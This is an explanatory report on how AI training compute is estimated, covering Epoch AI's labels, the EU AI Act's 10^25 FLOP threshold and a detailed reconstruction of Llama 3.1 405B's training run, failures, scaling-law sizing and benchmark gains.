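# Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth: what Meta's disclosed training compute shows about scaling after GPT-4

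## How training compute is counted, and what developers disclose

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication, and they measure the speed of a chip or a cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Models of the same design generally perform better when their developers train them with more compute, so the figure serves as a rough measure of a model's scale, and the European Union uses it in law.

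Most leading developers do not disclose how much compute they use for training, but Meta has been more open. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B with a technical account of its training run, which took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. In April 2025 it announced a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with enough detail for Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI training runs, to estimate its compute at about 5.2×10^25 FLOP. Meta then delayed Behemoth and, at last report, had not released it. Both models are usually compared with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. How much larger Meta's runs were than GPT-4's depends on how the compute figures are calculated, and some of those figures are much more certain than others.

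### Tokens, parameters and model designs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. In pre-training, the main stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

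A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only some of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and they can be a small fraction of the total. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

### Counting operations

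When a developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the chips multiply incoming values by parameters and add up the products, so each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. For every layer, the chips compute two sets of corrections, one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass back to the layer before it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts each set at roughly the same number of FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter,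 which brings the total to about 6.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out the step that updates the parameters, which takes little compute because developers do it once per large batch of text. It also overcounts embedding tables, which turn tokens into numbers, because they hold parameters but need almost no arithmetic.

For MoE models, the formula counts only active parameters. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) describes the 17-trillion-token pre-training corpus of Trinity Large, an MoE model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. One pass over that corpus takes about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1×10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly rank the run above Llama 3.1 405B.

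### Counting chip time

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each chip achieved and by the time they ran. The achieved speed is the chip's peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes, times the utilisation, which is the share of that peak used for the model's own arithmetic.

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6×10^22 FLOP. If the company uses 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, then each chip delivers 4×10^14 FLOP/s and the run lasts 150,000 seconds, a little under 42 hours. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed each delivers and the length of the run gives the same total, 1,000 × 4×10^14 × 150,000 = 6×10^22 FLOP.

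An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the 42 hours would have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 30% gives 4.5×10^22 FLOP, and 50% gives 7.5×10^22. For that reason, Epoch AI counts operations wherever it has enough information, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its database.

Chips fall well short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips across the network. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large training runs. The percentage also depends heavily on how engineers divide the work among the chips. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) cites 47% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 1,500 chips with a well-chosen division of work, and 19.7% on 10,000 chips of the same type without one.

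Post-training has made utilisation harder to estimate. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and an automatic signal rewards the good ones. Chips are less busy when generating text than when training on it. In a study of developers' research spending, Epoch AI assumed 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, but the total operations are also hard to count because developers rarely publish how many tokens their models generated during training. A count based only on pre-training tokens excludes all of this work.

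### Compute-optimal training

The formula also shows that a developer with a fixed compute budget faces a choice. Doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. To find the best split, researchers use scaling laws, fitted formulas that link a model's error to its size and its data. Faiz and colleagues reproduce the best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published in 2022:

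L = A/P^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α, β and E are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. A model is compute-optimal when it has the lowest loss possible for a fixed amount of training compute, 6 × P × D. At that point, making the model slightly larger would lower the loss by exactly as much as the matching cut in data would raise it.

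Before 2022, developers used most of their extra compute to train larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Their rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, became a reference point for the field.

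"Optimal" here refers only to the training budget. A small model costs less to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may train it far past the compute-optimal point. The DatologyAI Team cite Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B, which was trained on 28 trillion tokens, more than 20,000 per parameter. They report that their own 3-billion-parameter model outperformed it in their multilingual comparison with about a tenth of the compute, and they credit better-selected training data. DatologyAI's business is data selection, so it has an interest in that result. Still, the comparison illustrates that a FLOP count measures the compute used in training, and that two runs of the same size can produce models of quite different quality.

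### The GPT-4 baseline

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 has no figures for compute, parameters or training tokens. The widely used figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP is Epoch AI's estimate from second-hand accounts of the hardware and the length of the run. The GPT-4 entry in Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* table lists 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s, so that cluster would reach 2.1×10^25 FLOP in about 31 days at full speed, or in 62 to 104 days at 50% to 30% utilisation. That is a plausible length for a run of this kind, but OpenAI has not confirmed any of the inputs.

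Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4's training compute is 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP, so any comparison with GPT-4 is uncertain. On the central estimate, Llama 3.1 405B used 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, but across the interval it could have used anywhere from slightly less to 4.6 times as much.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI has used two sets of labels for its figures. In its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it sorts 33 models into "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". High-precision figures mostly come from parameters and tokens or from the developer's own statements. Low-precision figures rest on weaker evidence, such as a remark about the training cost or an estimate worked back from benchmark scores. Most of the speculative entries have no figure. For these, Epoch AI infers from the model's quality and its developer's stock of chips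 that the run must have passed 10^25 FLOP.

In the database, the label "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Each record takes the label of its least certain entry among compute, parameters and dataset size, which may be why GPT-4 is "Speculative" despite its much narrower compute interval.

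| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Label in the 2025 list | Label in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | 340 billion, published | 9 trillion, published | 1.8×10^25 | High-precision | Confident |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 500 billion, unconfirmed | 8.35 trillion, inferred | 2.5×10^25 | High-precision | Speculative |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2.1×10^25 | Low-precision | Speculative |
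| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3.6×10^25 | Low-precision | Speculative |

NVIDIA's entry lacks only the training duration, which can be estimated from the other figures. The company published the parameter and token counts, the number of chips (up to 6,144 H100s) and their utilisation (41–42%). Together these imply about 84 days of uninterrupted training on the full cluster.

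The 2025 list labels its Doubao-pro entry "high-precision", but the inputs to the estimate are close to rumour. The parameter count comes from a post on a Chinese investors' site. For the token count, Epoch AI started from a reported 500 terabytes of data, assumed that ByteDance used a tenth of it, and converted that tenth into tokens. The label seems to reflect the method of calculation, which is an exact multiplication, more than the quality of the inputs.

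Nine of the 33 models on that list have the high-precision label. Two of the nine are Meta's, Llama 3.1 405B and Behemoth, and none comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, Epoch AI could not determine even the number format used to train many prominent recent models, because their developers had published fewer technical details than developers once did.

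### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must assess and mitigate those risks, which according to the European Commission include risks to fundamental rights and safety and the loss of control over the model.

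A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. The notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Both ways of counting are acceptable if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Outsiders cannot estimate GPT-4's compute nearly that precisely, but providers need not publish the figures they give the regulator. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but its obligations continue while the Commission considers the case.

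The legal count is also broader than the one usually published. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation and fine-tuning alongside pre-training, whereas Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately. For a distilled model, the Commission counts the original model's compute as well as the distillation's, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer therefore cannot avoid the rules simply by releasing a small model distilled from a large one.

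The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left this threshold at 10^25 (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026).

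Whether the threshold should stay at 10^25 FLOP is in dispute. The Act's preamble calls for an "initial" threshold that the Commission adjusts as algorithms and hardware improve. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold stays the same, the number of models classed as having systemic risk will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

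## Llama 3.1 405B: how the compute was spent

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published with the model on 23 July 2024, describes the Llama 3.1 405B training run. Meta pre-trained the dense, 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. This took almost 50 times as much compute as training the largest Llama 2 model.

### The training data

Much of the text came from the web. Meta's engineers removed duplicate pages and near-duplicate documents, then deleted lines that appeared more than six times within a group of 30 million documents. They also used small classifiers to select higher-quality pages. For one classifier, they created training examples by writing down their quality requirements and using Llama 2's chat model to label which pages met them.

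The final data mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. During training, the engineers raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages in the later stages, and cut back on sources that turned out to be poor.

Meta also changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. On a sample of English, each token covered 3.94 characters on average, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. The model could process about 24% more English for the same number of FLOP, a gain that doesn't appear in compute figures.

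### Three stages of pre-training

In the first and by far the longest stage, the model trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. Meta started with small batches (a batch is the text the model processes between two parameter updates) to keep early training stable, then moved to larger ones for efficiency. The batch grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million, and then to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. At those sizes, the stage would take between 1.1 and 1.2 million updates in total, close to the 1.2 million in Meta's training schedule.

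In the second stage, Meta trained the model to handle long documents. Over about 800 billion tokens, it lengthened the sequences in six steps from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. At each step it waited until the model had recovered its scores on short texts and could reliably find a single fact planted in a long one. Meta left this stage until late because of attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the others in the sequence. Doubling the length of a sequence roughly quadruples the compute that attention needs.

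In the last stage, annealing, Meta steadily reduced the size of the updates to zero while training the model on especially good data. It then averaged several saved versions of the model to produce the final one. The paper gives the length of annealing as 40 million tokens, which is probably a mistake for 40 billion, since 40 million tokens would fill fewer than three batches. Either way, annealing used well under 1% of the compute.

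### Checking the total

The formula from the previous section gives 6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12 = 3.79×10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. Epoch AI bases its entry on the same two inputs, so its agreement with Meta is not independent evidence.

A benchmarking guide from NVIDIA gives 2.17×10^16 FLOP for training the 405B model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. There are 1.9 billion such sequences in 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 4.1×10^25 FLOP, about 9% more than Meta's figure. The gap is about the size expected from attention, since the factor of 6 covers only arithmetic done with parameters and leaves out the comparisons between tokens.

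It is also unclear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion from the long-sequence stage. Meta's overview describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens in 8,000-token sequences, "followed by" training on longer ones. If the 800 billion are extra, the formula adds 1.9×10^24 FLOP, or 5%, and the actual increase would be larger because attention takes much more compute on long sequences. All of these corrections are much smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's figure.

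The hardware gives a separate check. Meta reports the speed that each chip reached in three configurations:

| Chips | Sequence length (tokens) | Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

At 400 TFLOP/s (400×10^12 FLOP/s) each, 16,384 chips deliver 6.6×10^18 FLOP/s and would need about 67 days of uninterrupted running to reach 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That is 26.4 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip such as the H100, running for one hour. The model card, an information sheet Meta published with the models and included on the *Llama 3.1 8B* page, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model.

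The two numbers agree well. Meta's chips spent a little over 90% of the time on useful training, and dividing 26.4 million hours by 90% gives 29.3 million. Slower training on long sequences could account for some of the remaining 1.5 million hours, as could post-training, if the model card includes it.

The run's length in calendar time is less certain. The GPU-hours on the model card equal 78 days on 16,384 chips or 157 days on 8,192, and Meta has not published how long it used each number of chips. In a post of 12 March 2024, Meta (2024) described Llama 3 training as "ongoing" on the cluster it used for the 405B model, and in April The Decoder reported that the largest Llama 3 models were still in training. Meta's engineers later wrote of "a period of months" in @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024).

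Because the 405B model's training compute is public, researchers can use the model to test cruder ways of estimating compute. Epoch AI left the model out of the data for its benchmark-based method and estimated 2.6×10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. When it also left out the smaller Llama 3 models, it estimated 4.6×10^25, about a fifth too high. Across all the models Epoch AI tried, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

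### How Meta split the work across chips

According to @Scale, the model and its intermediate results take up more than 700 terabytes of memory during training. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so Meta had to divide both the model and the data across many GPUs.

In the main configuration, Meta arranged the 16,384 chips into 128 groups of 128, and each group worked on different text (data parallelism). Within a group, Meta divided the model's 126 layers among 16 sets of eight chips (pipeline parallelism). The eight chips in a set, normally in a single server, shared the arithmetic of each layer (tensor parallelism). For very long sequences, Meta used eight larger groups and also split each sequence into pieces (context parallelism).

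The arrangement depends on the speed of the connections between chips. Chips that share the arithmetic of a layer must exchange results before they can start the next step, so they need the fastest links, which are inside a server. Groups that work on different text can fetch what they need from each other while they are still computing, so they can tolerate slower links. Meta's cluster consisted of eight sections of 3,072 chips, and the network between sections had only a seventh of the capacity that full-speed traffic would require.

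That cluster was one of two that Meta had built with about 24,000 H100s each (Meta, 2024). One used an Ethernet network and the other InfiniBand, a specialised type of network, because each had drawbacks and Meta wanted experience with both. Meta trained the 405B model on the Ethernet cluster and left about a third of its chips out of the job. One reason may be that a very large job needs spare machines to restart on, as Meta's engineers stress.

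The utilisation figures are shares of the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the format Meta used. NVIDIA gives a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, so a utilisation percentage means little unless the format is known. Doubling the number of chips lowered utilisation by about two percentage points, because Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens and each group of chips had half as much text to work on at a time.

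Dividing 3.8×10^25 FLOP by the model card's GPU-hours gives an average of 342 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of peak, including stops. An estimate based only on the GPU-hours and an assumed 41% utilisation would be 4.5×10^25 FLOP, nearly a fifth too high.

### Why Meta chose a dense model

By 2024, mixture-of-experts models were a well-known way to get more out of a fixed amount of compute, but Meta chose a dense design "to maximize training stability" and used its own scaling laws to set the model's size. Meta reports few sudden jumps in the loss and no need to intervene to correct divergence, in which the loss climbs out of control. This is some evidence that the choice worked, although Meta describes no mixture-of-experts run of the same size for comparison.

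dblalock (2024) suggested another possible reason in a newsletter on new research papers. An MoE model has many more total parameters than a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token, and the chips have to exchange corrections for all of them. If that exchange limited the speed of Meta's training, the time needed would rise with the total number of parameters, making an MoE model a poor choice. The limited capacity between sections of the cluster makes this plausible, but Meta's stated reason is stability.

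The dense design takes more compute when people use the model, because every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server of eight H100s. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) reports that Meta converted the model to 8-bit numbers so that it would run on a single server.

Meta kept post-training simple for similar reasons. In each of six rounds, it fine-tuned the model on example answers, many of which the model had written itself. For each prompt, it generated 10 to 30 answers and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, a method called rejection sampling. It then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Meta thought more complex reinforcement learning tended to be less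 stable and harder to scale. It also tried proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and found that DPO took less compute and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

### Interruptions

At the speeds Meta reports, 16,384 chips took about six seconds to process a batch, and then all had to combine their results before starting the next one. A single faulty chip could therefore stop the whole job, which would restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

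Meta reported 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run, between eight and nine a day. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. If Meta's figure of more than 90% effective training time held over those 54 days, each interruption took up less than 17 minutes of training time on average.

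Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware and 58.7% to GPUs. Both percentages are probably too low. Its breakdown of causes lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%, and the 58.7% includes the same error. The counts do add up to 419. GPU problems account for 268 of them, or 64%, and everything except software faults and unexplained timeouts accounts for about 85%.

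Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses the same record to calculate a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. The run must have lasted longer than the 54 days the paper assumes, because even without stops, 16,384 chips at 400 TFLOP/s each would have completed only about 3.1×10^25 FLOP in that time, roughly four-fifths of the total. The rate still holds if all 16,384 chips were in use throughout, but it covers all unexpected interruptions, including software bugs.

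Epoch AI used that rate to estimate how often Meta should have saved its progress. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. With about 2.5 seconds per checkpoint, the best interval is about four minutes, and the total loss from saving and repeating work is 2.1%. Most of Meta's lost time must therefore have had other causes, such as restarting the job.

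Meta has since improved its record. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, against about 3.8 in the 405B record. The causes had also changed:

| Cause | 405B run, share of interruptions | Later job, share of interruptions |
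|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processors | 35.3% | 7.4% |
| GPU main memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | Not listed | 18.0% |
| Software bugs | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption | 1.4% | 5.5% |

Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, caused few interruptions in either job but was among the hardest problems to trace. In the later job, engineers traced 37 numerical failures to just seven servers, and some investigations took days.

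Other companies report similar results at smaller scale. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports effective training time of up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

It is less clear whether failures will hold back much larger runs. Epoch AI concluded that they will not. It calculated that a model of this size would have to be trained on about 70 million GPUs before failures took more time than training, and that saving checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs would raise that limit. Salpekar and colleagues, however, report that at only about 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

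The difference comes mainly from restart time, which plays little part in Epoch AI's calculation. Just connecting the GPUs to each other took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The 18-minute figure also looks pessimistic given the company's own record, since the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job would mean a stop about every 50 minutes. With a 10-minute restart, that would leave about 80% of the time for training.

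Meta's solution lets most of the cluster keep training while the group with the faulty machine recovers. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. In tests with 256 GPUs, the method did not significantly harm model quality.

### Power and heat

Because the GPUs worked in step, their power use rose and fell together. When they all paused to save a checkpoint or wait for one another, or when the whole job started or stopped, power use across the data centre could change by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta described as "stretching the limits of the power grid". At their rated 700 watts each, 16,384 H100s draw about 11.5 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

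The problem has grown with the size of the clusters. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), training sites now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, and their demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some recent data-centre projects did not get approval because training could destabilise the grid. It proposes putting batteries and filters in each server rack so that the power drawn from the grid changes gradually, over tens of seconds.

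Heat had a smaller effect: the 405B run's speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday warmth. Meta estimates the run's emissions at 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent based on the electricity grids that supplied it, and at zero after accounting for Meta's renewable energy purchases.

### What the figure leaves out

The 3.8×10^25 FLOP covers pre-training only and counts each token once, so it excludes work the chips repeated after failures. If Meta saved its progress as often as Epoch AI's calculation recommends, the repeated work came to about 1%.

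The total also leaves out post-training. Meta says its fine-tuning data includes over 25 million synthetic examples. If the 405B model wrote 30 candidate answers for each, at 310 tokens per answer (the average response length in that data), this would take about 2×10^23 FLOP, or 0.5% of pre-training. Six rounds on that scale would add 3%. This is a rough guess, since Meta has not published how many tokens its models generated, but post-training would have to be many times larger than this to change the total much.

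The compute used for experiments is harder to estimate. To choose the model's size, Meta trained many small models, each with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Even a hundred models at the top of that range would add less than 3% to the main run's compute. Meta also repeated these tests for different mixes of data, then followed up with larger models. The image, video and speech systems it developed alongside Llama 3 needed separate training.

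The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models took another 8.5 million GPU-hours, 27% as many as the 405B model used. The 3.8×10^25 FLOP figure is a good measure of the compute used to pre-train the 405B model, but only a lower bound on the compute Meta used to develop it, because Meta has published no figure for any large runs that it abandoned.

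## What the extra compute bought: Meta's forecast and Llama 3.1's results

Meta trained small models to choose the 405B model's size, and also used them to predict the finished model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

### How Meta chose the size

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the method. Meta set several compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. With 10^22 FLOP, for example, a 16-billion-parameter model can train on about 100 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion.

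Meta then measured each model's loss on text it had kept out of training. At any one budget, the losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the number of tokens. At one end, the models have too little data for their size, and at the other they are too small to make good use of their data. Meta fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best split for that budget. It then fitted a formula to the lowest points:

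N*(C) = A × C^α

C is the compute budget, N* is the best number of training tokens, and A and α are constants. At 3.8×10^25 FLOP, Meta's fit gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B came close to this, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The forecast is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla rule of thumb. Because α is above 0.5, the best number of tokens grows faster than the best number of parameters as budgets rise. α varies with the training data, so Meta could not simply reuse an existing value. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three values from DeepSeek, ranging from 0.42 to 0.55 depending on the dataset.

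### The printed constants

Repeating the last step with the constants printed in Meta's paper, α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, not 16.55 trillion. That token count would leave enough compute for a model of about 600 billion parameters. α has to be about 0.538 to give 16.55 trillion tokens with the same A.

The likely cause is rounding. Czech and colleagues give the paper's exponent, α, as 0.537, which produces 15.8 trillion tokens. At this scale, adding 0.001 to α raises the token count by 6%.

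Meta's actual forecast was less sensitive to α than this suggests. A small change in α has such a large effect because the formula is anchored at a budget of 1 FLOP, 25 orders of magnitude below the main run, while Meta's experiments were much closer to the main run's budget. If the fitted line is instead held fixed at the middle of the experimental range, around 2×10^20 FLOP, changing α by 0.008 moves the forecast by only about 10%. But the main run was still 3,800 times larger than the largest experiment, so any flaw in the experiments could have caused a large error in the forecast.

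### Whether the size was right

Czech and colleagues think there was such a flaw. They read the data points off Meta's published chart, repeated its parabola method, and got an exponent of 0.5368. They then fitted the full loss formula directly to the same points, which suggested that Meta's method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. By this estimate, the best model would have had more than 600 billion parameters and trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens.

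They trace the error mainly to the choice of model sizes. A parabola approximates the curve well only near its minimum. If most of the models tested at a given budget lie to one side of the true minimum, the fitted minimum shifts towards them. When they removed the points far off-centre and the budgets whose curves were nearly flat, the two methods agreed almost exactly.

If Meta's split was a mistake, it wasted little of the budget. Czech and colleagues calculate that a budget 6.5% smaller, split optimally, would have reached the same loss. They put the waste at $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million), or about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, which is more than three times the compute of the entire 8B run. Meta had noticed that its U-shaped curves became flatter at the bottom as budgets grew, and concluded that small changes in the split would not matter much. Any error was also toward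 a smaller model, which is cheaper to run.

The result depends on the researchers' assumption that the loss formula holds far beyond the range of the experiments. Neither they nor Meta trained a 600-billion-parameter model to check.

### Forecasting a benchmark score

A scaling law predicts loss, but developers also want to know how a model will do on particular tasks. Accuracy is hard to extrapolate from small models because it often stays close to chance until a model is large enough to do the task. Meta therefore made the forecast in two steps.

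First, Meta measured how much probability each of its small models gave to the correct answers on a benchmark. This log-likelihood improves fairly smoothly with compute even when accuracy does not. Meta fitted a straight line relating it to training compute and extended the line to the 405B model's compute budget.

Second, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve linking log-likelihood to accuracy. The curve is flat near chance accuracy, rises steeply in the middle and flattens again near 100%. To cover the upper part, Meta added results from its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small test models but used a different data mix and tokenizer.

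The paper shows this forecast for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast slightly underestimated the 405B model's score. That is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but the score was easy to forecast. After post-training, the 70B model scored 94.8% and the 405B model 96.9%, so any forecast that put the larger model ahead would have been close.

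Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried a similar method on eight benchmarks. They trained 16 small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, both predictions were within 2 percentage points of the true scores. The average error over all eight was about 4 points, and the method underestimated accuracy on ARC Challenge by about 17% of the true score. The largest model they predicted used about 200 times the compute of the largest of the 16 small models, a much shorter extrapolation than Meta's.

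Bhagia and colleagues also point out that compute alone doesn't show whether a model is compute-optimal or was trained for much longer. The first step of Meta's forecast uses only compute, so it suits the 405B model but not the 8B and 70B models, which Meta deliberately trained past the optimal point.

Even predictions of loss have limited accuracy. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to results from 485 published models. The typical error was about 4% at best, roughly the improvement from doubling a small model's training data in one experiment. Much of this error comes from random variation between otherwise identical training runs, which can change the loss by up to 3.5%.

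### Gains across the Llama 3.1 family

Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives about 7×10^23 FLOP for the 8B model and 6×10^24 for the 70B model, compared with 3.8×10^25 for the 405B model. The 70B model took nearly nine times as much compute as the 8B model, and the 405B model took about six times as much as the 70B model.

The table shows the scores Meta reported in July 2024, in percent. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MATH has competition problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

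| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | 32.8 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 41.4 | 59.4 |
| MATH | 51.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 80.5 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 92.0 |

The gains can be measured in percentage points or as the share of the smaller model's errors that the larger one avoided. A rise from 90% to 95% accuracy is 5 points but halves the errors.

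| Benchmark | 8B to 70B, points gained | 8B to 70B, errors removed | 70B to 405B, points gained | 70B to 405B, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.2 | 46% | 3.7 | 23% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.1 | 35% | 6.9 | 21% |
| GPQA | 13.9 | 21% | 4.4 | 8% |
| MATH | 16.1 | 33% | 5.8 | 18% |
| HumanEval | 7.9 | 29% | 8.5 | 44% |

On most of these tests, and on 14 of the 16 benchmarks in Meta's full comparison, the second step up in size raised scores much less than the first. The smaller increase in compute explains only part of the difference. Per tenfold increase in compute, the gain falls from 15 points to 5 on MMLU and from 17 to 7 on MATH, but rises from 8 to 11 on HumanEval.

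### Whether returns were diminishing

Scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute will reduce loss by less than the one before. The benchmark scores appear to show a sharper slowdown, but several things distort them.

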